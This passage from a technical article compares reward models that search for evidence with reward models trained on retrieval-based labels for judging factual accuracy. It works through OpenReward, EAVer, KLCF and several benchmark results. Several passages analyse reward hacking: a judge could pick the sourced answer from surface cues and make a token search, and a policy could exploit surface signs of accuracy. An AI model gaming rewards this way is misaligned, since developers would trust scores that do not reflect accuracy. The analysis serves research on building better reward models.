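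If the document were the page based on the parish register, the preferred biography would give the year as 1841. The one the model wrote from memory might give 1847 or omit the year. Using one model for both answers keeps their general quality and style similar, so the main difference should be access to the source. The researchers made over 27,000 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs this way, on general, scientific and medical questions. The answers are on average about twelve times as long as those in TARA.

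The label follows from how the model produced each answer, so nobody has to compare either answer with the document. This saves labeling work, but the label can be wrong about the facts. If the model can give the botanist's correct birth year without the document, both biographies are correct, but the label still ranks one above the other. The model could also misread the document and put an error in the preferred answer.

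A more serious risk is that the reward model learns to recognize which answer had the document, without checking anything. An example printed with the researchers' prompt, a question about a classifier for French literary texts, shows how this could happen. One answer opens with a disclaimer that the information provided doesn't discuss the topic and that what follows relies on the model's own knowledge. The other names the competition for which the classifier was built. A reader can guess which answer had the source without knowing anything about French literature. RM-R1, a reward model that doesn't search, improved from 54% to 68% on the researchers' test questions after training on the same pairs, so a model can clearly learn some things from the pairs that don't depend on searching. These include legitimate skills, such as noticing vague or incomplete answers, and shortcuts like this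 one. A reward model that guessed correctly from the opening line and made a token arXiv search, the suitable kind for a research question, would earn the full 1.5.

### What the model looks up

A search can also be too general to test anything. In one of the researchers' examples, OpenReward judges two answers about foreign influences on Romanian culture. Answer A is detailed and claims, among other things, that the traditional New Year's dinner includes a soup called "Sultan's soup". Answer B is a numbered list with little detail. OpenReward searches Wikipedia for "foreign influences on Romanian culture", finds a passage about Slavic influences, notes that it agrees with answer A, and chooses A because it is more specific. It never looks up the claim about the soup, which is one of the easiest to check. A reward model that preferred detail would also have chosen A, without searching.

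OpenReward's training reward measures only the verdict and the choice of tool, so it doesn't distinguish a search that determined the verdict from one that didn't affect it. FARCA's test from the previous section, which removes the evidence and measures how much the verifier's score changes, could in principle do so, but OpenReward's training doesn't use such a test.

OpenReward's stated reason for the Romanian search, to check whether either answer had missed something important, was sensible. A procedure that turns each claim into a query can't do this, because an omission leaves no claim to search for. *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) makes this check part of the evaluator's job by prompting it to research the original question independently, in addition to verifying key claims and citations in each research report by searching. For the botanist,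 independent research might turn up the expedition that made him known, which neither biography mentions.

### Learning not to search

Other designs make unnecessary tool use costly. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, describe TIR-Judge, a judge from Google and Emory University that runs code instead of searching. Its training reward multiplies the verdict by the conditions on tool use:

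$$R = R_c \times \big(0.1 + 0.9 \cdot \mathbb{1}[R_t = 1 \text{ and } R_f = 1]\big)$$

$R_c$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. $R_t$ is 1 only if the code runs without errors and the judge makes no more than three calls, and $R_f$ is 1 only if the output has the right format. On prompts about safety or general helpfulness, $R_f$ also requires the judge to use no tools, so a correct verdict with a needless call earns 0.1 instead of 1. In OpenReward, the judge could lose at most the bonus for the same behaviour.

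Xu and colleagues also leave out prompts on which the verdicts in a group are all correct or all wrong. In those groups, a tool bonus alone would determine the advantages. In one version of TIR-Judge, they alternate reinforcement learning with training on the judge's own successful attempts, keeping only the shortest attempt or the one with the fewest tool calls for each prompt. Without any worked examples from a stronger model, this version performed about as well as one that started with them. However, the rule about helpfulness prompts would be too crude for factual checking. Whether a biography needs a search depends on how much the verifier can check about its subject without one, and that can't be determined from the type of prompt.

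In *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the verifier's confidence determines whether it searches. The researchers trained it to check long answers claim by claim, though they haven't tested it as a reward for training another model. The verifier lists the claims in an answer, groups those about the same person or thing, and rates its confidence in each claim as high, medium or low. If its confidence is high for every claim in a group, it gives its verdicts without searching. Otherwise it searches, writes a short summary of the evidence, and uses that summary to check the whole group. One search for the botanist could settle his birth year, birthplace and profession.

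EAVer was again trained on worked examples, but needed far fewer than Themis. Claude Opus 4.8, which could see the correct labels, produced the examples, 1,447 usable traces with real searches. Zheng and colleagues computed the loss only on text the verifier has to write itself and excluded the search results, partly so that long retrieved passages wouldn't dominate the loss. Xu and colleagues also excluded tool outputs, to stop the judge from memorizing them. Both groups therefore left out the observation term that Themis used.

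EAVer made an average of 3.14 searches per answer across two test sets. VeriFastScore, which made the fewest searches of the older systems compared, averaged 15.62. Zheng and colleagues then tested EAVer on one of the test sets with its parts removed one at a time. Macro-F1 in the table averages how well the system identifies supported claims and how well it identifies unsupported ones.

| Version of EAVer | Searches per answer | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims accepted |
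|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 4.10 | 74.1% | 35.9% |
| No confidence rule | 7.65 | 72.2% | 36.1% |
| No grouping of claims | 6.35 | 71.8% | 39.4% |
| No reuse of evidence | 5.72 | 72.4% | 40.3% |

Every version that searched more did slightly worse. Over-searching therefore seems to hurt performance as well as waste time and money, perhaps because extra passages distract the verifier. But the differences in Macro-F1 are only about two points, and the versions differ in more than the number of searches.

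The last column shows a larger problem, which is that even the full system accepted more than a third of the claims that human annotators had marked as unsupported. Zheng and colleagues found that some of these were errors of judgement, in which EAVer had retrieved enough evidence but still gave the wrong verdict. They made 794 preference pairs from such traces, changing only the verdicts, and used DPO to correct the verdicts without rewarding any change in how the model searched. After this training, all three base models they tried accepted a smaller share of unsupported claims.

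Other errors probably come from misplaced confidence. On another test set, EAVer's verdicts were correct for 85% of its high-confidence claims, 67% of its medium-confidence claims and 80% of its low-confidence claims. The low-confidence claims often contained rare names or technical terms, which make search queries precise. Medium-confidence claims tended to look familiar, such as Zheng and colleagues' example that Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922. He received the 1921 prize in 1922, so a broad search returns pages with both years. The 15% error rate on high-confidence claims is more worrying for a reward model, because many of those claims would have had no search. If the verifier is wrongly sure that the botanist was born in 1847, a confidence rule won't trigger the search that could correct it.

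OpenReward's prompt encourages the model to search, and its training reward adds half a point for searching with a suitable tool. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) instead describes OpenReward as reasoning without tools by default and retrieving evidence only when what it has is too weak, a description that fits EAVer better.

Learning when to stop searching may be harder than learning when to start. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) gave search agents, which are models that answer questions by searching, a source that returned nothing useful. When asked, the agents judged the results useless 97% to 100% of the time on one set of questions, but they kept searching. After five useless results in a row, Qwen3-8B gave an answer on only 1 of 292 questions, and the other models did so on at most 7%. Otherwise they searched until they ran out of budget. The agents reliably acted on their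 own judgements and stopped only when the surrounding program forced them to. These agents were not reward models, and OpenReward's training may have made it better at stopping. But only its prompt tells it to give up after two failed searches, and a program that counted the failures and ended the search would be safer.

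## What does a reward model learn from labels that were made by retrieval?

OpenReward and EAVer learn to search, while a reward model trained on retrieval-based labels receives only the outcomes of searches it did not run. Its performance therefore depends on what it learns from those labels.

### How the labels are made

Checking facts by hand is too slow to supply labels in the numbers that training needs. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, cite the experience of the FActScore team, whose professional checkers needed about nine minutes per biography and charged about $2,000 for 505 of them. They replaced the checkers with a program:

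1. The language model writes several answers to each prompt.
2. The program computes each answer's FActScore, with Wikipedia as the source.
3. For every two answers to the same prompt, the one with the higher score becomes the preferred answer. Ties drop out.

Ten biographies of one person make 45 pairs, so the 296 people in the training set gave at most 13,320 pairs. A second set, with six answers to each of 900 medical questions, gave at most 13,500.

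Tian and colleagues kept every pair whose scores differed, however slightly, so some of their labels must be wrong. If two ten-claim biographies score 0.8 and 0.7, one mistaken verdict can make the scores equal and two can reverse the label. Keeping only pairs with a clear gap reduces this risk. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, sampled eight answers to each prompt and paired the best with the worst, which uses one of the 28 possible pairs. (Junliang Li, the first author, is not the Li who led the work on Themis.) But answers that far apart in score probably also differ more in length and detail, and a model trained on them can learn from those differences as well as from accuracy.

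A pair label also gives only one bit of information about two answers that may contain forty claims between them, and it doesn't show which claims were wrong. Labels on single claims are much more specific, and the program produces them before it ranks the answers.

### Labels from the model's own confidence

Tian and colleagues also made labels without any sources. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as "When was the botanist born?", and Llama-1-7B answered it 20 times. A program grouped matching answers, and the claim's score was the share of answers in the largest group. The method assumes that language models tend to answer consistently when they are right. As described, though, the score measures how consistent Llama's answers are, not whether they match the claim. If Llama answers "1841" 18 times out of 20, a claim that the botanist was born in 1847 still scores 0.9.

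They then trained Llama-2-7B on each set of labels and counted facts in its answers about people and illnesses that were not in the training data.

| Labels used | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect | Correct facts per medical answer | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Model confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |
| Retrieval | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |

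Training on either kind of label removed about 60% of the errors in biographies, so retrieval was hardly needed to teach the model to leave out doubtful claims. Retrieval did add correct facts, nearly five more per biography. These can't have come from the labels, which were about other people, so the model must have learned to state more of what its weights already contained. On medical questions, the retrieval labels also removed more errors than the other kind. FActScore was used both to make the retrieval labels and to count the facts, which could favour those labels, but human raters found a similar improvement in Llama-1, from 58% to 85% correct facts in biographies.

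Tian and colleagues used DPO to train the policy directly on the labels, without a reward model. A reward model trained on labels is separate from the policy, so it can also rate unlabelled answers, including those from a different policy.

### FENCE still reads the evidence

Training on retrieved material doesn't make a reward model independent of retrieval either. *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes FENCE, an 8-billion-parameter verifier from Carnegie Mellon University and Meta. The researchers started with public datasets in which people had judged whether a document supports a claim. Most of those documents were news stories or Wikipedia pages, so the researchers had a larger model, Llama-3-70B-chat, search Bing, Wikipedia and Google's Knowledge Graph for other documents about the same claims. They kept a new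 document only if the larger model's verdict based on it matched the human label. The larger model also wrote critiques explaining its verdicts, and the researchers filtered these critiques in the same way.

FENCE takes a claim and a document and outputs a critique and one of three labels: supported, contradictory or unverified. When Xie and colleagues used it to score a policy's answers, tools fetched documents for every claim, so FENCE acted as the verifier inside a tool-using reward model. It learned to compare a claim with a text, which doesn't require knowing the subject. On a benchmark of ten datasets for this task, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and on unsupported claims) was 74.7%, compared with 71.8% for the same model trained on the original data alone.

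### The best possible score without the evidence

Take a scorer that reads a single claim and outputs a number $s$ between 0 and 1. The label $L$ is 1 if the retrieved evidence supported the claim and 0 if it didn't. The usual training loss is

$$-L \log s - (1-L)\log(1-s)$$

Now suppose the scorer's weights contain nothing about a whole class of claims, such as the birth years of obscure botanists. It can't tell them apart, so it has to give them all the same score. If the evidence supports a share $p$ of them, the average loss is

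$$-p \log s - (1-p)\log(1-s)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $p/s = (1-p)/(1-s)$, so the loss is lowest at $s = p$. If the evidence supports 30% of such birth years, the best score for each is 0.3, whether the year is 1841 or 1847, and the average loss can't go below 0.61. Labels for ten thousand more botanists would make the 0.3 estimate more precise, but the two years would still get the same score.

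In general, if $h(c)$ stands for everything the weights allow the scorer to detect about a claim $c$, its best score is

$$s(c) = P(\text{the evidence would support } c \mid h(c))$$

A verifier that also reads the evidence can do better, because one clear passage moves the probability close to 0 or 1. The formula also describes evidence rather than truth. If the labels count missing evidence against a claim, the scorer learns to predict whether the claim is documented, and it gives lower scores to true claims that no source mentions.

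An experiment confirms that reward models fall back on the average label in this way. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained reward models built on Llama 2 7B to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They classed a question as unfamiliar if the original model did badly on it. The answers to unfamiliar questions were all correct in one training set and all incorrect in another, while half the answers to familiar questions were correct in both sets. As new questions became less familiar, the model trained on the first set gave scores closer to 1 and the model trained on the second gave scores closer to 0, whether or not the answers were correct.

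### Stored facts, surface signs and calibration

The term $h(c)$ covers three quite different things that a scorer might use.

The reward model might have stored the fact. If its weights encode that the botanist was born in 1841, a policy can earn the reward for the birth year only by giving the correct one. This makes the reward hard to exploit, but it doesn't help the model judge answers about other botanists. Fine-tuning also seems to be a poor way to add facts. Kang and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model lacks the associations that would connect an unfamiliar question with its answer, so predicting the typical label is an easier way to lower the loss. But they tested models on new questions, so their results don't show how well a model can memorize the ones it trained on.

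Xie and colleagues cite earlier findings that training a model to state facts it barely knows can make it hallucinate more. So when they corrected errors in their training answers, they deleted any false claim that the policy answered "unknown" to when asked about it, instead of correcting the claim. This is weak support for the idea, because the share of correct facts rose only from 64.4% to 65.4% on 100 test prompts. The result also concerns a model that writes facts rather than one that scores them.

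Surface signs of error carry over to new topics more easily. An exact date in the life of an obscure person is more likely to be wrong than a general remark about the person's profession, so a scorer can lower its loss by marking down precise details wherever they appear. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) found such cues in FEVER, a dataset of claims paired with evidence. Classifiers that read only the claim did about as well as the best ones that also read the evidence, and models trained on FEVER did much worse on a test set built without the cues.

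A policy can exploit surface signs of accuracy without becoming more accurate, by dropping details that lower its score or by phrasing invented claims the way supported claims are usually phrased. Training on retrieval-based labels does seem to change style as well as accuracy. When Llama-1 was trained with DPO on such labels, GPT-4 rated its answers as less conversational than the starting model's on 77.5% of 40 questions, and Tian and colleagues noticed simpler, more direct sentences.

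Calibration is the third possibility. A scorer is calibrated if, for example, the evidence supports about 70% of the claims it scores at 0.7. This requires a reliable signal of when to trust the knowledge in its weights, but no new facts. Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, looked for this signal in the internal activations of three models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their method, INTRA, trains a simple classifier on each of the model's middle layers and combines the results. The training claims came from PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying popularity, and the test claims used different entities and question templates. INTRA was still the best method at every level of popularity, including the rarest. It had no labels for any of the test entities, so it must have learned a way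 of reading the model's own knowledge.

The signal weakens when the kind of text changes. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested eight trained methods on nine datasets with all three models. They measured how often a method ranks a false claim as more suspect than a true one, where guessing gives 50%. INTRA averaged 73.3%. Using the probability that the language model assigns to the sentence, which requires no training, gave 68.8%. Five of the eight trained methods did worse, even though one of the nine datasets matched their training data. One method reached 73.1% with Phi-4-mini and 53.0% with Ministral 8B. A scorer that works well on the topics and the model it was developed with may do little better than guessing elsewhere.

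Developers have begun to use such classifiers in training. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses one to predict whether a name or other entity in the policy's text is hallucinated, and others to predict the reward for correcting or retracting it.

A well-calibrated reward model can lose its calibration once a policy trains against it. Suppose the evidence supports 90% of the claims that score 0.9. The other 10% earn the same reward, so if they are easier for the policy to produce, training will make them more common. The share of supported claims will then fall below 90%, while the score stays at 0.9. Common misconceptions are an obvious risk because they probably appear often in the training data of both the policy and the reward model.

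Kang and colleagues argue that scoring a false claim too high does more harm than scoring a true one too low, because only the first mistake trains the policy to make things up. They compared two reward models, both trained on FActScore labels worth +2 for each correct fact and −3 for each incorrect one. The first was trained on answers written by GPT-3.5, many of which contained correct facts that the reward model's base, Llama 2 7B, could not check, so it learned to give unfamiliar claims high scores. The second was trained on Llama 2 7B's own answers, which were usually wrong on unfamiliar subjects, so it learned to give claims about those subjects low scores by default. In biographies, the share of true facts was 47% before reinforcement learning, 53% after training against the first reward model and 64% after training against the second. In plot summaries, it was 45%, 54% and 80%. These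 models are old and small, but the practical lesson is that it matters who wrote the labelled answers. A low default also gives low scores to true claims about obscure subjects.

### KLCF: a checklist and a truthfulness model

KLCF, built by Li and colleagues at Baidu, is the fullest example of a reward trained on retrieval-based labels. It does all its retrieval before reinforcement learning starts. The base model writes eight answers to each of about 13,000 prompts. A program extracts the claims from these answers, finds ten passages for each claim in a July 2025 copy of Wikipedia, and has Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct label the claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information to judge.

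A filter removes duplicates and unimportant items from the supported claims, and the remaining claims become the **factual checklist** for their prompt. With the 14-billion-parameter base model, this reduces 38 true claims per prompt to 11. During training, a small verifier compares the policy's answer with the checklist and marks each item as consistent, contradictory or missing. The recall reward is the share of all items that are consistent. The precision reward is the share of consistent items after missing items are excluded.

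The **truthfulness reward model** learns from both supported and refuted claims. It takes one claim, without any evidence, and outputs a score between 0 and 1. The truthfulness reward is the average score of the answer's claims.

Suppose the botanist's checklist has ten items, including the birth year 1841, and the policy's biography agrees with six, gets the birth year wrong and leaves out three. Recall is 0.6 and precision is 6/7, or 0.86. If the truthfulness model's scores average 0.8, the weights that worked best give

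$$\tfrac{1}{4}(0.6) + \tfrac{1}{4}(0.86) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8) \approx 0.76$$

before small adjustments for general quality, format and length.

Only the truthfulness model is fully a label-trained reward model. The checklist is closer to a saved search result. It can correct the birth year even if no weights contain it, but only if the prompt has a checklist and one of the eight sampled answers gave 1841. KLCF isn't meant to teach the policy any fact that the base model never states.

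To see how much the truthfulness model learned from its labels, Li and colleagues tested it on balanced sets of 3,000 claims and compared it with the same base model given a few examples in its prompt.

| Base model | A few examples in the prompt | After training on the labels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.1% | 81.9% | 3.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.0% | 83.5% | 2.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.0% | 83.3% | 1.3 points |

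The gains are small for such a large number of labels, and they shrink as the model grows. Most of the accuracy was present before any training on the labels, as one would expect if labels mainly train a model to output information it already contains. The truthfulness model may do better in actual use because the policy trains on the same prompts that supplied the labels, so facts the truthfulness model has memorized can help.

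The mix of labels also affects the scores. For the 14B model, about 552,000 claims were supported and only 26,000 refuted. Li and colleagues repeated the refuted claims three times and discarded supported ones until there were two for each refuted one. A scorer that fits this mix will be too pessimistic. If the evidence supports 90% of some class of claims, the expected score is about 0.46. The order of the scores doesn't change, and Kang and colleagues' results suggest that scores that are too low are safer than scores that are too high. Li and colleagues also left out another 115,000 claims that lacked enough information. The truthfulness model was therefore never trained on claims like the one about the fern collection, which are the claims that other reward formulas treat differently.

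Training the 14B policy with different parts of the reward shows what each part contributes. LongWiki is a test of long answers based on Wikipedia, and its recall counts supported claims up to a limit of 32. The last column shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers to the base model's on LongFact, another set of prompts for long answers.

| Reward | FActScore | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | Preferred on LongFact |
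|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 46.8% | 0.435 | 0.661 | – |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 0.424 | 0.678 | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness model only | 69.6% | 0.724 | 0.369 | 36.8% |
| Full KLCF | 61.2% | 0.552 | 0.681 | 94.6% |
| FActScore run during training | 54.8% | 0.473 | 0.532 | 54.7% |

When the truthfulness model was the only reward, the policy became far more precise but lost nearly half its recall, because leaving claims out raises the average score. The checklist counteracts this by rewarding coverage, and the two rewards together beat the search-based reward in every column.

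That comparison doesn't show that scoring without evidence is better, because the search-based reward had no term for coverage. When Li and colleagues started instead from a model that had already had supervised training, the search-based reward gave higher precision than KLCF on LongWiki (0.647 against 0.597) and a higher FActScore. Adding a term for the number of claims to the search-based reward raised its combined score for precision and recall from 0.510 to 0.610, compared with 0.651 for KLCF. The FActScore tests also used the same verifier and the same copy of Wikipedia as the labels, so part of KLCF's gain there could come from fitting that particular verifier.

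The gain in speed is clearer. Computing the reward took about 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 for FActScore with an external search service. A whole step, including writing answers and updating weights, took 212 seconds instead of 1,141, which makes training 5.4 times as fast. The preparation took about 20 hours, and training saves that much time in roughly 80 steps.

### How stored knowledge ages

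Li and colleagues describe the checklists and reward models as permanently reusable, even for models of other sizes. Their procedure doesn't fully support this, since they built separate training data and a separate truthfulness model for each of the three sizes. Kang and colleagues' experiment supports building them separately, because it showed that a reward model is safest when its labelled answers come from a model that has about as much knowledge as the reward model.

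Facts also change after the labels are fixed. The botanist's birth year will probably stay the same, but the head of a company or the population of a city will change. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) examined five widely used factuality benchmarks and found that a considerable portion of their samples were out of date, which made evaluations unreliable. The study covered test questions, not reward models, but the mechanism should be similar. How quickly a scorer's accuracy declines remains an open question. If a company appoints a new head in 2026, no label from July 2025 can support the new name. A policy that gives the new name may get a low score because the scorer's weights connect the post with the predecessor, and further training then pushes the policy back to the old name.

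The surface signs of error that a reward model learns, and its calibration, can go out of date even when the facts don't, because both depend on the kinds of mistakes in the labelled answers. A newer policy with more knowledge may be right about many details that its predecessor usually got wrong, but a reward model trained on the older policy's answers would still mark those details down.

A tool-using reward model can also become outdated if its index stays fixed, like OpenReward's 2018 copy of Wikipedia, but developers can fix this by switching to a newer copy. To update a label-trained reward model, they have to check the claims again and retrain it, and the new labels have to override any outdated facts the base model learned in pretraining.

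## Which design judges factual answers more accurately?

*OpenReward* comes closest to comparing the two designs directly. It trained RM-R1, which never searches, on the same set of about 27,000 pairs as the OpenReward model. The preferred answer in each pair is the one written with a document, so the retrained RM-R1 is roughly a reward model trained on retrieval-based labels. Both models then judged 2,000 new pairs: 500 on general questions from Wikipedia, 500 on scientific research and 1,000 on medicine. The paper also tested large general models, first without tools and then with documents retrieved through FacTool, a fact-checking toolkit. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

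| Judge | Searches? | Wikipedia | Scientific | Medical | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 | No | 55.4% | 54.8% | 52.3% | 54.2% |
| RM-R1 after training on the pairs | No | 66.0% | 73.0% | 65.0% | 68.0% |
| OpenReward, 4 billion parameters | Yes | 81.0% | 82.4% | 82.6% | 82.0% |
| OpenReward, 7 billion parameters | Yes | 93.0% | 90.0% | 91.0% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | No | 70.0% | 48.2% | 44.0% | 54.1% |
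| GPT-4o with tools | Yes | 76.4% | 58.6% | 53.4% | 62.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | No | 74.6% | 49.2% | 51.1% | 58.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with tools | Yes | 75.6% | 56.1% | 58.0% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | No | 75.0% | 46.0% | 33.0% | 51.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with tools | Yes | 77.0% | 48.0% | 34.0% | 53.0% |

Training on the pairs raised RM-R1's average by about 14 points, and the larger OpenReward model scored another 23 points above that. Giving a general model tools helped much less, adding about 9 points for GPT-4o, 5 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 2 for DeepSeek-V3.1.

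### What the 23-point lead measures

Search probably explains part of OpenReward's lead over RM-R1, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. Both models started from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, but RM-R1 had already been trained as a judge on about 72,000 other examples, which may have helped or hindered its later training. A cleaner test would train OpenReward on the same pairs with the same method, but without search tools. The version rewarded only for its verdict comes close to this test because it mostly stopped searching, but *OpenReward* doesn't report how much that version's accuracy fell.

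The test pairs were also made the same way as the training pairs, so a high score shows only that a judge can pick out the answer based on a source. Search could make this easier in a way that doesn't carry over to ordinary fact-checking. In the experiments, OpenReward could search Wikipedia, scientific papers and the medical database PubMed, which are the kinds of collection the source documents probably came from. If a query returns the passage the preferred answer was based on, OpenReward only has to pick the answer that resembles it. When a policy writes the botanist's biography from memory, no such passage exists.

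The large general models scored surprisingly low on the medical pairs. DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the preferred answer only 33% of the time. Random guessing on 1,000 pairs would almost never score below 45%, so DeepSeek must have systematically favoured the answers written without the document. Reversing all its verdicts would have given 67%, slightly more than RM-R1 scored after training. Either many of the medical labels are wrong, or some feature of the answers written without the document leads language models to choose them regardless of accuracy.

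The second explanation has a precedent. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) gave judges pairs of computer programs, one correct and one a failed attempt by GPT-4. Judges without tools chose the correct program only 26% to 42% of the time, possibly because language models favour text that resembles their own. An answer written from memory may have the same advantage over one that follows a document closely. Training on pairs of such answers could correct this preference without any searching, which may account for some of the improvement in both RM-R1 and OpenReward.

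OpenReward's lead nearly disappears on answer pairs from other sources. RRM-7B, which starts from the same base model but doesn't search, scored 54.3% on the researchers' own pairs, 37 points below OpenReward. On PandaLM and RewardBench, two general sets of answer comparisons, OpenReward averaged 78.5% and RRM-7B averaged 78.1%.

RewardBench includes chat, safety, code and maths, where there is often little to look up, so this doesn't make search useless. RRM-7B was also trained on 420,000 examples, compared with 27,000 for OpenReward. RM-R1 averaged 70.5% on the two sets, but its training data overlap substantially with the RewardBench test cases, whereas OpenReward's barely do. Still, the results don't show whether the 37-point lead depended on hard factual questions or on how the researchers made the pairs.

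A human evaluation gives some independent support. Three volunteers rated judgements on 30 cases from each of five datasets, on a scale from 1 to 3. For factuality, OpenReward averaged 2.83, DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 2.47 and RM-R1 averaged 1.73. I give this more weight than the size of the 23-point lead, though 150 cases is not many.

### Themis gained little from search

When Li and colleagues trained a single model on all seven tools, Themis, the earlier reward model, scored 17.7 points higher than the same base model without tools. Very little of this improvement came from looking up facts. We can tell because the reported percentages let us work out the number of test pairs for each tool, and so how much each tool contributed.

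| Test pairs | Number | Without tools | Themis | Change in correct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 300 | 33.7% | 90.9% | about +172 |
| Calendar, weather, calculator, code and chained tools | 751 | 86.6% | 99.3% | +96 |
| Wikipedia search | 284 | 92.6% | 93.3% | +2 |
| Google search | 134 | 72.4% | 64.9% | −10 |

Translation accounted for about two-thirds of the total gain, partly because the model without tools did much worse than guessing on it. On the two kinds of search combined, the model judged eight fewer pairs correctly with tools than without them.

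When Li and colleagues trained a separate model for each tool, Themis scored 76.1% on Google questions, compared with 65.1% for the model without tools. But the model without tools improved to 72.4% when its training included the pairs for the other tools, so the best Themis result of this size is only five pairs out of 134 ahead of the best result without tools. That lead could be due to chance, and so could even the ten-pair loss in the table.

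Li and colleagues attribute the decline on Google questions to the variety of sources in the data, especially material from Reddit, which overlaps with other domains and makes the task harder to learn. The labels may also contribute, because these pairs come from WebGPT's comparisons, where people chose the answer they preferred, and a search can't show which of two accurate answers someone liked more. A larger Themis with 33 billion parameters scored 73.7% on the same questions after training on all the tools, but there is no model of that size without tools to compare it with.

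The Wikipedia questions have clearer right answers, but search had little room to improve accuracy on them because a 7-billion-parameter model without tools already chose correctly 93% of the time. The model may have known many of the answers, or it may have recognized something about the wrong ones, which GPT-4 wrote.

Themis also failed to generalize in a later test by Findeis and colleagues, scoring between 48.0% and 49.5% on their datasets, no better than guessing. They had expected a small model to do somewhat worse than theirs, but not this badly, and they say faults in their setup may be responsible.

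### Adding search to a strong judge

Findeis and colleagues built a better test of factual judgement. They had GPT-4o-mini write two answers to each of 100 prompts that call for long, factual replies. They then manually added one to three errors, such as a wrong name or date, to one answer and tried to keep its style the same. They also corrected any obvious errors in the other answer. The labels therefore reflect a known difference in accuracy, unlike OpenReward's.

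The judge checks both answers with a web search based on SAFE. A language model then reads the results and chooses an answer. If the tools seem irrelevant to a pair, the system uses an ordinary judge that doesn't search.

Given a short prompt to pick the better answer, GPT-4o chose correctly 63% of the time. The system with search reached 81%. But GPT-4o reached 78% without search when a longer prompt, taken from the chatbot benchmark ArenaHard, had it write its own answer before judging. Adding the search system to this setup raised accuracy only to 80%.

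The 80% and 81% results come from almost the same system, because Findeis and colleagues reused the same search runs for both and the ordinary judge decided only about 2% of the pairs. The system with search was right about 80% of the time. Its advantage over the judge without search was 18 points or 2, depending on that judge's prompt, and a two-point difference on 100 pairs is too small to mean much.

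A judge's accuracy also depends on how it uses its tools. When Findeis and colleagues gave GPT-4o a search tool and a code tool without the surrounding steps, it did not improve notably on any of four datasets. With the ArenaHard prompt, it often stopped following the required output format, so the program couldn't read its verdicts. Similarly, in OpenReward's results, general models gained much less from tools than the model trained to use them.

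Search can also make judgements worse when facts aren't the main issue. On RewardBench's chat and safety pairs, the system lost up to 2 points, even though it fell back on the ordinary judge for 74% of those pairs. In nine of the 30 errors that Findeis and colleagues read, the system had used the wrong tool, for example by checking the facts in two answers when the right choice was the one that refused a dangerous request. In 18 of the 30, including six of those nine, the judge was wrong with or without tools.

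The evidence for search is stronger on short answers. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2025), in *TALE*, had language models judge whether an answer to a question was correct. Their system writes a query from the question alone, reads three results and summarizes them, notes what is missing, and writes a better query. After three rounds it gives its verdict. They compared its verdicts with those of three graduate researchers, using Cohen's kappa:

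$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the share of answers on which the judge and the people agree, and $P_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 when they agree perfectly. A judge that accepted every answer would have a kappa of 0, even if people accepted 90% of them.

The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini judging its own answers to 300 questions from each of two datasets. AmbigQA contains ambiguous questions, and HotpotQA contains questions that require facts from more than one source.

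| Method | Kappa on AmbigQA | Kappa on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict, no search | 0.381 | 0.375 |
| Majority of ten verdicts, no search | 0.515 | 0.493 |
| Majority of three different models, no search | 0.609 | 0.527 |
| One search | 0.658 | 0.583 |
| Full system, with three searches | 0.914 | 0.701 |

A vote among three models without search achieved at least 70% of the improvement that one search did. So when a study compares a single verdict with a system that searches, part of the improvement may come from extra computation rather than from search. But the full system did clearly better than the vote, especially on AmbigQA.

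Judges without search mostly erred by accepting wrong answers. When GPT-3.5 judged its own answers on AmbigQA, it accepted 81% without search and 64% with the full system. Kang and colleagues found that accepting wrong answers is more damaging in a reward model than rejecting correct ones.

These kappas probably overstate how well search would work on long, obscure biographies, because the questions come from popular public datasets and their answers should be easy to find online. The judges without search were general models with no training on retrieval-based labels, as were those in the tests by Findeis and colleagues. Both studies therefore compare search with no search, rather than a tool-using reward model with a label-trained one.

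### How closely people agree on facts

Developers often validate an automatic judge by measuring how often it agrees with people, but people also make factual mistakes. On the 100 pairs from Findeis and colleagues, three annotators chose the answer without the planted errors in 77% of judgements, excluding the 18% that were ties. The system with search did slightly better than the annotators.

People also disagree about which claims are factual. For *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), two graduate students independently labelled 200 claims from the FActScore dataset as factual or not, and agreed on 73.0% of them. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, agreed with one student on 76.5% of the claims and with the other on 77.0%.

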